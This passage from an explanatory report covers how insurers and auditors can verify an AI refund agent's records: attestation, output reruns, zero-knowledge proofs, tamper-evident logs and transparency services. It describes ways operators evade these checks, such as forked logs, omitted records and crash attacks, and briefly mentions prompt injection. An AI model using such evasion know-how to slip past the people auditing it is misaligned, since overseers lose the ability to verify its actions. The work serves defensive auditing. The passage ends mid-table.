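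Tampering that begins and ends between two checks may leave no trace. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who stays within the expected pattern of behaviour will not trigger an alert. They also say that infrastructure checks cannot detect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions manipulate a model.

The framework protects the operator better than it protects the insurer. The platform vendor sets the reference values for the operating system, and the retailer, which runs the application, can't override them. But the retailer supplies the reference values for its own programs and the list of permitted behaviour. It could list a proxy without a limit as the correct one and still pass the check every minute. The insurer should require each result to include the digest of these reference values, and compare it with the digest of the set that its own reviewer approved.

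### Rerunning a sample of requests

An auditor who distrusts the retailer's hardware can repeat the computation on other hardware. This is trivial for the refund policy, because the same amount and the text of version 12 always produce the same verdict.

A language model's output is harder to reproduce, even with deliberate randomness turned off. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model performs billions of such additions. Servers group requests from different customers into batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds. The resulting differences are usually too small to change the model's choice of words. But when two possible next words have nearly equal scores, a small difference can change which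 one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces). After the lab rewrote the key operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the server noticeably slower. An operator that controls its own servers can accept that slowdown, but otherwise the auditor has to allow for some differences when comparing outputs.

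Comparing two complete answers is a poor test because a single early difference can change much of what follows, which is one reason agreement was so low for some models in Zhou's comparison. A better method is to keep the recorded answer fixed. The auditor gives the reference model the original prompt and the first *n* tokens of the recorded answer, then measures how close the model comes to choosing the recorded token *n* + 1. Repeating this for every position takes little time because the model can process all the positions together. If the answer came from the named model, most tokens should match exactly and the few others should be near misses.

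*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) adds to this idea by having the operator and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines all the "random" choices in an answer. This leaves a cheating operator little room to explain differences as chance. An auditor can measure the differences between honest runs on various machines and set the tolerance just above them. The method detected a switch to a cheaper, more heavily compressed version of the model within 300 tokens of output. It ranked a cheating sample as more suspicious than an honest one in more than 99.9% of pairs.

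That figure measures ranking, not the error rate at a particular threshold, and even small error rates add up over many answers. If an audit raises a false alarm on one honest answer in 1,000, and the auditor tests 300 honest answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Auditors should therefore investigate a single mismatch before accusing anyone.

The size of the sample determines what the audit can find. If the retailer used the wrong model for a fraction *p* of requests, and the test detects each case with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of *n* is approximately

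1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, a perfect test and 300 samples, the chance of catching at least one refund that used the wrong model is about 95%. If only one of March's 84,210 refunds used the wrong model, the chance that a sample of 300 includes it is about 0.4%. Sampling can therefore catch a retailer that routinely uses a cheaper model to save money, but it is almost useless for finding a single false record. In a dispute over one refund, the auditor would rerun that request.

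The retailer must deposit digests of its records before the auditor picks the sample. Otherwise it could rerun only the chosen requests on the correct model and hand over those answers. The retailer also has to keep the seeds, the sampling settings, the software version and the full prompts, which include customers' private messages.

A successful rerun shows that the recorded answer fits the named model, but not that the customer received that answer or that the payment tool ran only after the limit check. The rerun also requires the model's weights, so for a closed model the provider has to do it or let an approved auditor do it on the provider's premises. Sending the prompt to the provider's public service again is a weaker test, because the provider might have updated or withdrawn the model since March.

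### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, the insurer can check a computation without repeating it and without seeing the weights. First, the model's owner publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Let W be the weights, C the commitment, x the input and y the output. Each proof then establishes this statement:

there is a W such that C = commit(W) and y = f(W, x)

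Here f is the public description of the model's structure. If the owner switches to other weights, the owner can't produce a valid proof for the old commitment. The input can also stay private behind its own commitment.

A proof links the answer to the committed weights, but the commitment does not show whether they belong to a well-tested model or a bad one. For that, someone who tested the model has to sign a statement that includes the same commitment. The verifier must also read the exact claim the proof establishes, to catch cases like Beshane's dummy circuit. Because proof systems work with whole numbers, f is usually a rounded version of the model, so the operator must either serve that version to customers or accept that a few answers will differ.

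Proving time has been the main obstacle. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a GPU, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkPyTorch* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported about 150 seconds per token with a Llama 3 model, so a 60-token reply to a customer would take about two and a half hours to prove. Both models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Later systems may well be faster, so an adopter should look up current figures before ruling the method out.

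The retailer would not have to prove every answer. If one proof takes 15 minutes of GPU time and a GPU costs $2 an hour, proving a million conversations a year would take 250,000 GPU-hours and cost $500,000. But a proof can be made later, as long as commitments to the weights, the input and the output existed on the day of the conversation. Proving only the disputed conversation would then cost about 50 cents, which is reasonable for a $480 dispute.

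Proving the limit check takes far less computation than proving that a model ran. A retailer could prove that $480 is within the limit in a committed policy and keep the rest of the policy secret. That might interest a bank that doesn't want fraudsters to learn its thresholds. It adds little for the refund, because the insurer needs to see the $500 limit anyway.

### Choosing between the three

| | Hardware attestation | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof |
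|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the insurer must trust | The chip maker, whoever controls the machine, and the reviewer of the program | The auditor and its copy of the model | The mathematics and the software that implements it |
| Cost | A protected machine, plus milliseconds for each check | One rerun for each sampled request, plus storage of prompts | Minutes to hours of computing for each answer, on 2024–25 figures |
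| Use with a closed model | Possible if the provider runs it in a TEE and shares the reports | Only with the provider's help | Possible without revealing the weights, if the provider makes the proofs |
| Can it wait for a dispute? | No | Yes, if the retailer deposited digests in time | Yes, if the commitments existed in time |
| Can it show that the check controlled the payment? | Yes, if only the attested program holds the payment key | No | No |

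The last row matters most to the retailer's insurer. The insurance policy pays only if a $500 limit was in force, which requires that refunds couldn't bypass it. Recomputation and mathematical proofs can confirm that $480 is under the limit, but they can't show that the payment depended on that check. The best evidence would come from an attested proxy that holds the only copy of the payment key and runs on a machine the retailer rents but doesn't control.

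The insurer can accept weaker evidence of which model ran if the proxy enforces the refund limit, because the limit then applies whichever model requests the refund. An insurer that bases its premium on the model's error rate would need stronger evidence, which only the provider can supply for a hosted model. Until providers offer attested reports or proofs with their answers, the realistic choice is a signed reply that names the exact model version, with occasional reruns supervised by the provider.

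## Make the log show alteration, gaps and loss

An attested proxy can give the insurer a trustworthy record of the $480 refund, but the retailer's agent made 84,210 refund requests in March. Somebody could alter the record of any one of them in June, a crash could destroy it, or the software might never write it. Methods for exposing alteration date from the 1990s and add little overhead. Protecting records from a crash delays every refund. Records that were never written are the hardest to deal with, because detecting the omission requires evidence from outside the log.

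### Five records in a hash chain

The hash chain *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ) is easiest to follow with numbers small enough to check by hand. Replace SHA-256 with a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund and the limit, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 0. Suppose the true limit was $400 and the retailer later changes it to $500 in the third record. (A real forger would change all five records, but one edit is enough to show the effect.)

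| Record | Refund | Limit | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | $400 | 435 | 435 |
| 2 | $120 | $400 | 565 | 565 |
| 3 | $480 | $400, changed to $500 | 835 | 935 |
| 4 | $60 | $400 | 305 | 005 |
| 5 | $210 | $400 | 745 | 645 |

For the third record, 7 × 565 + 480 + 400 = 4,835, which leaves 835. If the retailer changes only the limit, an auditor who recomputes the hash gets 935, which doesn't match the stored value. If the retailer replaces that hash too, the fourth hash no longer matches. But if it replaces the last three hashes and signs them again, the chain is consistent, and only someone who noted 745 at the time can detect the change.

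With the toy function, a forger could adjust another amount until the chain ended in 745 again. With a real hash function, this is infeasible. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves this by working backwards from two different lists of records that end in the same hash. If the inputs to the last step differ, someone has found two inputs with the same hash, which is impractical. If they are the same, then the last record and the hash before it are also the same, and the argument moves back one step. Since the lists differ somewhere, it must eventually reach two different inputs with the same hash. (If one list is longer, the forger might instead need an input that hashes to the chain's exact starting value, which is just as impractical.) The insurer therefore needs to hold only one 32-byte hash to detect a change to any record before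 it.

The last record in a hash chain is the easiest to alter or delete undetected, because no later hash depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested an edit and a deletion at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 agent events. The hash chain exposed all of them except the edit and the deletion at the final event. Grouping the events into Merkle trees of 100 exposed those two as well. Neither method could detect a second, internally consistent version of the log. To detect one, the verifier had to compare the log with hashes published elsewhere, in this case on a public blockchain.

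The full system took about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost of publishing the hashes for 100,000 events at $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. They assumed one event a second, which fills a batch of 100 in under two minutes. The retailer's agent makes only about two refund requests a minute, so its batches would stay open for almost an hour, during which an intruder could rewrite them. An agent that logs few events should close its batches at fixed times.

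### Destroying old keys

An intruder who takes over the retailer's server and its signing key could rewrite every record since the last hash that an outsider holds. *Forward-secure logging* prevents this by changing the key after every record and destroying the old one. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee first defined the property formally. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a complete scheme in the late 1990s. Applied to the refunds, it works like this:

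1. Before the first refund, the retailer's server sends a secret starting key, A₀, to a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each record, the server computes the next hash in the chain and then a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the current key can produce.
3. The server hashes the key to get the next one, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases Aᵢ.
4. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can derive every later key and check every tag.

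An intruder who breaks in after the refund finds only a later key. The intruder can delete the refund's record but can't forge a replacement, because nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover the earlier key. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no method can protect records written after the break-in, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it. They also say the scheme is worthwhile only if the server can't send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. An online retailer's server usually can, so it may be simpler to send out each record's hash as the record is written.

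The scheme gives much less protection against the retailer itself, which could keep a copy of A₀. The insurer could rely on the key changes if they happened inside a TEE running a program that its reviewer had approved. MACs are also a problem in a dispute, because anyone who can check a tag can also produce one. An insurer with A₀ could forge a record of a $900 refund, and a court couldn't tell which side had made it. A standard for records that must convince third parties should therefore require digital signatures, whose keys can also change over time.

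*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) criticises the scheme as slow to verify, because the checker has to derive all the keys in order. This matters little for refunds, since a laptop can compute the roughly 51,000 hashes needed to reach record 51,377 in a fraction of a second.

Missing records at the end of the log are a more serious problem. According to *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019), changing keys does not by itself reveal them. One remedy is a single tag that covers the whole log and changes with every entry. Another is Schneier and Kelsey's closing record, whose absence looks suspicious. But an ordinary crash also leaves a log without one. In a *crash attack*, an intruder removes the latest entries and makes the machine look as if it had crashed. Blass and Noubir, who first described this attack,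 found that it worked against every secure logging system of the time.

A logging scheme that is secure in theory can also be implemented insecurely. Modern Linux systems include forward-secure logging in journald. *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (2023) found several vulnerabilities in it, one of which let an attacker forge past entries without being detected by the checking tool. Debian's security notice *CVE-2023-31438* describes how an attacker could cut off the end of a sealed log and resume sealing, after which the check showed no error. The vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a vulnerability. A standard for runtime records should include a set of deliberately damaged logs, including one with its end cut off, and require every verifier to reject them.

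Another logging program, syslog-ng, combines several of these protections. According to the Arch Linux manual page *SECURE-LOGGING(7)*, it uses a new key for each entry, numbers the entries and maintains a MAC over the whole archive.

### Signed syslog

Many servers send log messages to a central collector through a protocol called syslog. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010), an IETF standard also known as RFC 5848, adds signatures without changing the messages. The sender periodically sends a *signature block*, which contains the hashes of up to 99 earlier messages, the number of the first one, and a signature over the block. If a block covers messages 1 to 50 and the collector has nothing that matches the 37th hash, message 37 is missing.

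Message numbers start again at 1 after a restart, so each block also includes a session number that should rise every time the signer restarts. Runtime records need something similar, or two refunds could share a number. Signing in batches also delays signatures. In one suggested configuration, a block goes out within five minutes, so a refund at 10:32:07 might not have a signature until 10:37:07. The standard has the same weakness as the hash chain. Kelsey and colleagues warn that whoever controls a private key "can sign anything it pleases".

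There is little public evidence that anyone uses RFC 5848, the standard for signed syslog messages, though some products may well support it. *To implement RFC 5848 (Signed Syslog Messages)?* (Schütte, 2011), a message to a FreeBSD mailing list, describes adding the feature to another operating system, NetBSD, in 2008, while the standard was still a draft. The final version encodes signatures differently, so NetBSD's did not match it. Schütte never found time to finish a FreeBSD version. The developers of rsyslog, a logging program, signed log files with outside timestamps instead. They have since marked their guide to one such service, *How to sign log messages through signature provider Guardtime*, as deprecated. NetBSD's experience is a good reason to settle the encoding and publish sample signatures before anyone ships software.

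### Surviving a crash

Suppose the proxy approves the $480 refund, sends the request to the payment company and then loses power. If the record was still in memory, it is lost, even though the money has been sent. Operating systems often report that data has been written when it is still in memory. To be sure the record is saved, the proxy has to force the system to write it to disk and wait until the write finishes.

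Beshane measured how waiting affects performance in a study published in August 2026. The prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, ran in four modes: checking the policy without keeping a record, signing a record but leaving it in memory ("buffered"), forcing the record's data onto the disk, and forcing both the data and the file's metadata onto the disk. Beshane tested each mode with one, four and eight parallel workers and three prompt sizes, and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 720 runs of 1,000 measured requests each. The table gives the results for four workers and medium-sized prompts.

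| Mode | Median delay | Delay of the slowest 1% | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.9 microseconds | Over 3 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record | 142 microseconds | Over 238 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Data forced to disk | 16.0 milliseconds | Over 34 milliseconds | 240 |
| Data and metadata forced to disk | 16.0 milliseconds | Over 30 milliseconds | 244 |

Requests spend most of the 16 milliseconds in a queue, because the prototype keeps records in order by numbering them and writing them to disk one at a time. Each write takes about 4 milliseconds, so the prototype can record roughly 250 requests a second regardless of the number of workers. With four workers, a request typically waits for about four writes, or 16 milliseconds, and with eight the median delay is 32 milliseconds. At the retailer's rate of two refunds a minute, requests would rarely queue,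 so the realistic delay is closer to 4 milliseconds. At 242 requests a second, the prototype could record all of March's refunds in under six minutes.

The exact figures may not carry over to other systems. Beshane tested one computer with a simple text-matching policy and no network or language model, and other disks could be much faster or slower. Forcing a record to disk protects it only if the disk has stored what it reports as stored. It also does not stop someone from replacing the whole log with an older copy that is still internally valid.

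The prototype returns a signed confirmation with each decision. The confirmation marks the record as durable if it has been written to disk, and as not durable if it is still buffered. Suppose the server crashed at 10:33 and the insurer can't find the refund's record. If the retailer allowed buffered records, it can plausibly blame the crash, and the insurer can't distinguish an accident from a deletion. If the proxy always waited for the disk write before releasing a refund, a crash alone doesn't explain the gap, so either the disk failed or somebody removed the record.

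A standard should therefore require a signed statement of whether the record was durable when the system released the action. The proxy signs the record before writing it to disk, so the record can't include the result of that write. It can include which mode was in force, and the result can go in a separate confirmation or the next record. An outsider who keeps the confirmation can later ask the retailer for the matching record.

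Recovery after a crash needs strict rules too. When Beshane's prototype restarts, it discards an incomplete final record but will not open a log that has a damaged complete record or a missing number. Checking and sorting 100,000 records took about a second.

### Losing records under load

Heavy traffic can cause a log to lose far more records than a crash does. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues studied logs of the requests programs make to an operating system, such as opening a file. In seven stress tests, QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data. Their own system, Nitro, lost no more than 2.2% and performed 10 to 25 times better.

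They also added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper protection. The share of entries eAudit lost rose from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%, depending on the test. Nitro avoids this partly by letting each processor core sign its own entries. Its entries are also much smaller, averaging 24 bytes in one test compared with 850 for Linux's standard audit logger. A retailer that adds signatures to an existing logger should therefore measure losses at peak load with signing switched on. If the logger drops an entry before signing it, the signatures won't reveal the loss. If it drops one after signing, the signature check may fail just as it would after tampering.

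Nitro also helps an auditor work out how much of a damaged log is still usable. If one tag covered a whole month, a single altered entry would cast doubt on every entry that month. Nitro saves encrypted tags along the way, and the auditor can use them to find a point up to which the log is intact. The encryption prevents an intruder from cutting the log short and reusing an old tag. But Nitro protects only entries made before the intruder took control. Signed entries can also stay in memory for a second or so, where a power failure could destroy them, so a standard has to require durability separately from tamper-evidence.

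Two refunds a minute won't overload any of these systems. Nitro would be more useful for recording other activity on the retailer's server, such as who opened the refund policy file and when.

### Records that nobody wrote

If the retailer's software issues the second refund without recording it, the hash chain is still unbroken, every signature is still valid, and the disk still holds everything it received. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because the log alone can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder. They suggest running the gateway to the agent's tools inside a TEE, which would make the gateway harder to bypass but would not rule out every other route to the tools.

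Consecutive numbers alone don't stop the retailer from removing a record, renumbering the rest and signing them again. They are more useful if an outsider also receives them. The proxy could reserve number 51,377 before the payment and send it to the payment company as the refund's reference. If the retailer later deleted that record and renumbered the others, its log would no longer match the payment company's list.

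A *heartbeat* is a short signed record that the proxy writes at fixed intervals, even when nothing else happens, and that contains the latest record number. It helps distinguish a night with no activity from one when somebody switched off recording. If the proxy sent a heartbeat to an outsider every five minutes, there would be 8,928 in March, and nobody could secretly cut more than about five minutes of records from the end of the log. Heartbeats would not reveal refunds that bypassed the proxy, because they would continue as normal.

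Beshane's prototype stops completely after a failed write, rather than refusing only the refund it can't record, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. A full disk would therefore halt all refunds. That is tolerable for a retailer, but an agent that dispatches ambulances should probably carry on without a record. A standard could let operators choose between these rules and require them to declare which one they use.

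### Matching the log with other people's records

The best test for omissions is to compare the log with records kept by the other party to each action. For March, the payment company's list has one more refund than the retailer's log. Matching the two by reference number shows that the missing entry is the second refund to the camera customer. A refund that appears only in the retailer's log would also need explaining, since the payment might have failed or the retailer might have invented the entry.

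Customers can also hold evidence. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging scheme for smart devices in which the person or system using a device always asks for signed proof that the device logged the interaction. Several auditors collect these proofs, and the scheme works if at least one honest auditor sees them all. A similar scheme for refunds would help customers whose money never arrived, but it would not expose the second camera refund, because the fraudster who received it has no reason to hand over the proof.

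Two companies can also protect each other's logs against later changes. Schneier and Kelsey describe how two machines can regularly exchange their latest chain hashes, with each recording the other's hash in its own log. If the retailer and the payment company did this every day, the retailer couldn't secretly rewrite its March entries without the payment company's help. The exchange would not reveal a refund that the retailer had never recorded.

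### How many actions to check

A computer can match every refund against the payment company's full list in seconds, so there is no need for a sample. Sampling is useful when each check takes effort, such as phoning a customer or requesting a bank statement.

The formula for rerunning a sample of requests works here too. If a fraction *p* of all actions have no record, an auditor who checks *n* known actions at random finds at least one gap with a probability of about

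1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of actions are missing, checking 300 finds a gap with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The auditor must take the sample of actions from a source that the operator does not control. If the auditor picks 300 entries from the retailer's own log, every one will have a record, no matter how many refunds are missing from the log. As with reruns, the retailer must deposit the log's final hash before it learns which actions are in the sample.

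A clean result does not rule out omissions. One per cent of March's refunds is 842, worth up to $421,000 under a $500 limit. The auditor would need to check about 3,000 actions to have the same 95% chance of detecting an omission rate of 0.1%.

The formula also assumes a random sample of everything, which is inefficient if the retailer hides only certain refunds. Suppose 400 refunds in March exceeded $490 and the retailer left 20 of them out of its log. A sample of 300 from the whole month would have about a 7% chance of including at least one of the 20, while a sample of 60 from the 400 large refunds would have a chance of over 95%. The auditor should therefore sample the most valuable or most disputed actions at a higher rate.

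The payment company never sees refusals, so the auditor can create known ones by having testers pose as customers, ask for refunds above the limit and note the time of each refusal. The retailer must not be able to recognise the testers, or it could record their conversations and leave out others. If the retailer fails to record 5% of its refusals, 59 such tests would give the auditor a 95% chance of detecting this.

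## Register records with an outside log and verify them

The payment company's list can reveal a refund that the retailer never logged, but it doesn't include the refund limit. A retailer that wanted to hide its real limit could keep two complete logs for March, one with a $400 limit for its own managers and one with a $500 limit for the insurer. Engineers call this *forking* a log. Both logs would have unbroken hash chains, valid signatures and a heartbeat every five minutes. The retailer could also keep a single log and replace it once a dispute begins.

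An outsider who saved a hash in March can detect a replacement. A fork is harder to detect, because the insurer and the regulator may hold hashes from different branches and won't notice until they compare them. If the retailer has to register its records with a transparency service that both consult, it must choose a version on the day of the refund, and anyone who reads the log can look for a second one. For this to work, the service has to prove that a record is in the log and that no entry has been changed or removed since a reader last checked.

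### Proofs of inclusion and growth

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define a Merkle tree that SCITT also uses. It has one rule for hashing a record and another for joining two hashes:

```
leaf = H(0x00, record)
node = H(0x01, left, right)
```

The opening byte differs so that nobody can pass off two joined hashes from inside the tree as a record. With seven records, the tree looks like this:

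```
                root
             /        \
        h1234          h567
        /    \         /   \
     h12      h34    h56    h7
     /  \     /  \   /  \
   h1   h2  h3   h4 h5   h6
```

To prove that record 4 is in the log, the service supplies h3, h12 and h567. The insurer hashes the record to get h4, joins it with h3 to get h34, joins that with h12 to get h1234, and joins that with h567. If the result equals the root the service signed, the record is in the tree.

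An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the Merkle tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below it. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 records (2²⁰) therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and doubling the log adds one more hash.

A *consistency proof* shows that a service has only added records to the end of its log. Suppose the insurer saved the root when the log had three records. That root was the hash of h12 and h3. When the log has seven records, the service supplies h3, h4, h12 and h567. The insurer hashes h12 and h3 together and checks that the result matches the saved root. It then computes the new root from all four hashes and checks that it matches the one the service has just signed. Both calculations use h12 and h3, so if both roots match, the first three records must be the same in both trees, unless the service found two different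 inputs with the same hash. For a log of 1,048,576 records, a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

### How Certificate Transparency works

These proofs already protect the web. When a browser connects to the retailer's shop, the site presents a certificate that links its domain name to a public key. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and a careless or compromised one could give an impostor a certificate for the retailer's domain. Certificate Transparency makes such mistakes visible. Laurie and colleagues describe the process:

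1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits a draft of it to a log.
2. The log checks that the draft comes from an authority it accepts, which keeps out junk, and returns a signed timestamp. This is a promise to add the entry.
3. The authority attaches the timestamp to the finished certificate, and browsers can reject certificates that lack one.
4. The log adds the entry to its Merkle tree and signs the new root.
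5. *Monitors* download every new entry. The retailer, or a firm acting for it, looks for certificates that it never requested.
6. Anyone who has seen a signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence of a broken promise.

The fifth step depends on someone who can recognise a bad entry. *Transparency Logs*, an article from transparency.dev, an open-source project that builds such logs, compares an unread log to a shop's security footage that nobody watches. The footage helps investigators after a theft but doesn't prevent it. A domain's owner can spot a false certificate because it knows which ones it requested, but it is less obvious who could check refund records. The payment company could recognise a false amount and the insurer a false limit, but the retailer can't publish its customers' records for them to browse. A log of refund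 records will therefore mostly help settle disputes afterwards.

Let's Encrypt, a large certification authority, divides its certificate logs by period, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. Each part accepts only certificates that expire within its period. A log for runtime records could start afresh every quarter, so that no part grows without limit. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a log that the company retired because of a software bug. Because logs can fail, the retailer should register important records with two services, which SCITT allows.

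### SCITT's four parts

SCITT extends this method from certificates to signed statements of any kind. For the refund, it works like this:

- The retailer creates a *signed statement*. Its signed header names the issuer (the retailer) and the subject (the refund agent), and its content is the refund record or the record's hash.
- The service applies its *registration policy*, the conditions for admission. At a minimum, it must authenticate the issuer and check the signature.
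- The service adds the statement to its log and returns a *log receipt*. In the format that Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, define, this contains the log's size, the statement's position, the hashes for the inclusion proof, and a signature over the root.
- The retailer attaches the log receipt to the signed statement. The result is a *transparent statement*.

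Birkholz and colleagues require a SCITT service to register a statement before it releases the log receipt, whereas a certificate log may promise to add an entry later. The service must also register its own admission policy in the log, so an auditor can repeat the checks that applied to any entry when it was registered.

Registration may take many seconds. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) therefore lets the service reply with an address where the retailer can collect the log receipt later. The refund proxy should save its record to disk, issue the refund and then collect the log receipt. A proxy that approves million-dollar payments should probably wait for the log receipt before approving each one.

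The same draft lets a retailer leave the content out of a signed statement, but the service still needs that content to check the signature. A retailer that wants to keep a record's content from the service must instead sign a statement about the record's hash.

SCITT can't stop the retailer from registering false records or withholding true ones. Birkholz and colleagues tell relying parties to reject any statement for which they can't find a log receipt from a service they trust. If the insurer follows this advice, it will reject any unregistered refund record the retailer presents. But the advice doesn't help the insurer discover the second refund, because the retailer would never present the record of it.

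The order of log entries is also weak evidence of the order in which the retailer signed the records, because the two need not match unless the registration policy requires it. If someone steals the service's signing key, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. The retailer should keep all its signed statements in case it has to register some again.

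### Equivocation and witnesses

A dishonest transparency service can equivocate by forking its log, just as the retailer could. With the retailer's help, it could show the insurer a branch with the $500 limit and the regulator a branch with the $400 limit. Both would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each branch is consistent with itself. Toraman points out that an inclusion proof covers only the version of the log the service chose to show. An insurer that gets its log receipt from the retailer and never contacts the log can't detect another version. Laurie and colleagues accept that each certificate log is a trusted third party for this reason, and leave the remedy to other specifications.

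One remedy is to have independent witnesses countersign the log's state. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, requires a witness to remember only the latest size and root it has signed for each log:

1. The log sends its new size and root, the size that the witness last signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and compares the old size with its own memory. If they differ, it refuses to sign.
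3. If the consistency proof is valid, the witness saves the new state and returns a dated signature.

The witness has to save the new state before it replies, and must not let two requests for the same log interfere with each other. Otherwise, a slower request could overwrite a newer state with an older one, and the log could then branch from the older state. The witness never receives the records themselves, so it would sign the root of a log even if the refunds recorded in it were false.

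An honest witness won't sign both branches of a fork. Suppose the insurer and the regulator use the same list of five witnesses, and each accepts a root only if three of them have signed it. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, so the service can't fork the log unless at least one witness is dishonest. If each requires four signatures, a fork takes at least three dishonest witnesses. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, where *k* is more than half of *n*, a fork takes at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses.

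This protection disappears if the insurer and the regulator have no witnesses in common. The service could show a different branch to each group of witnesses, even if every witness is honest. It could also show a monitor an old root with genuine signatures, which would hide everything registered since. A careful monitor would notice this from the dates on the signatures, but the protocol's text treats keeping monitors and other readers on the same version as unfinished work.

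Working witnesses exist, but many of the public ones are for testing. Google lists witnesses for development and staging (a rehearsal for full service) but describes its production witness as still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs". Google's team also runs ArmoredWitness, a network that can serve logs of any content. *Can I get a witness network*, from transparency.dev, acknowledges that the network depends on that one team's reputation and that the field needs more independent operators. An insurer that wants to rely on witnesses in court may have to pay for guaranteed service.

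### Who should run the log, and what would it learn?

Emirdag gives the job to an independent "evidence custodian", which could be a commercial firm or an industry association. The insurer could also run the log. It couldn't forge the retailer's signature, but it would gain if an inconvenient record disappeared, so the retailer would need to keep the receipts it gets from the log. The payment company has less at stake in the insurance dispute and already knows the amounts, but the retailer pays it, and it may not want the work. An association funded by both retailers and insurers seems the best choice, because neither side could easily pressure it into helping them cheat.

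The retailer could also run its own log and have outsiders, called witnesses, countersign it. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from July, takes this approach to web certificates. Each certification authority logs everything it issues, while other parties check the log, countersign it and can keep a copy. With witnesses, the retailer couldn't rewrite or fork the log without their help, so Emirdag's view that tamper-evidence is void when one company runs both the agent and the log holds only if there are no witnesses. But witnesses keep only the log's sizes and root hashes, so they couldn't restore the log if the retailer deleted it. The insurer should therefore also require an outside copy.

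Even if a transparency service receives only hashes, its operator can still see who issued each statement, what it concerns and when it arrived. Each log receipt also reveals the log's size. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only breach notices, where each new log receipt would reveal the number of earlier breaches. If the retailer had a log to itself, anyone with two of its log receipts could count the statements registered between them. Sharing a log with other companies would obscure the retailer's own total.

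Toraman's profile requires the service to check the refund record's format and the original signature inside the statement, and to refuse registration if it can't find the right key. This keeps forged records out of the log, but it gives the service more information because the service has to read every record.

### Register batches instead of single records

The retailer can build a small Merkle tree every five minutes and register only the root, instead of registering every refund separately. This reduces the number of registrations in March from 84,210 to 8,928, with an average of about nine records per batch. If the retailer also registers empty batches, those registrations can replace the heartbeats.

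The insurer now needs two inclusion proofs. If the batch has 16 records, the proof from the refund record to the batch's root takes four hashes. The proof from the batch's root to the root of a log with 1,048,576 entries takes 20. The two proofs total 768 bytes. Ten retailers of this size would together take about a year to create that many log entries.

Until a batch closes, the retailer can still change the records in it. Batching also lets the retailer put both the $400 and the $500 versions of record 51,377 in one batch and later reveal only one. To prevent this, the retailer should commit to the batch's first record number and record count along with the root, and the standard should require records to appear in numerical order, so that each number has only one possible position in the tree.

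The service needs only the hash of these values and the five-minute period that the batch covers. Anyone can then look for two batches with the same period, but they have to download the whole log because, according to transparency.dev, a log can't prove that its search results are complete. An auditor who also receives the details of every batch in March can check that the record numbers continue from one batch to the next without overlaps.

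### Verify the refund record

Months after the refund, the insurer receives the transparent statement from the retailer. To verify it, the insurer also needs the neighbouring records, the public keys of the retailer and the service, the release manifest and its files, the attestation result, and the coverage statement for March. Some formats require much less, such as VERIDIC's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026), whose four-step check requires only the record, the previous hash and the issuer's public key. The check verifies the content hash, hash chain, signature and numbering, but does not establish whether the named policy ran.

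Cardillo (2026), in *RER Run Artifact Format*, another draft submitted to the IETF, sets three rules that suit a longer procedure too. The verifier must not depend on the software that produced the record. It must recompute each hash instead of trusting the one in the file. It must also run every check even after one has failed, so that an auditor can see exactly what went wrong. For the refund, the insurer would work through these ten checks in order:

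| Check | What the insurer does | What failure looks like | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
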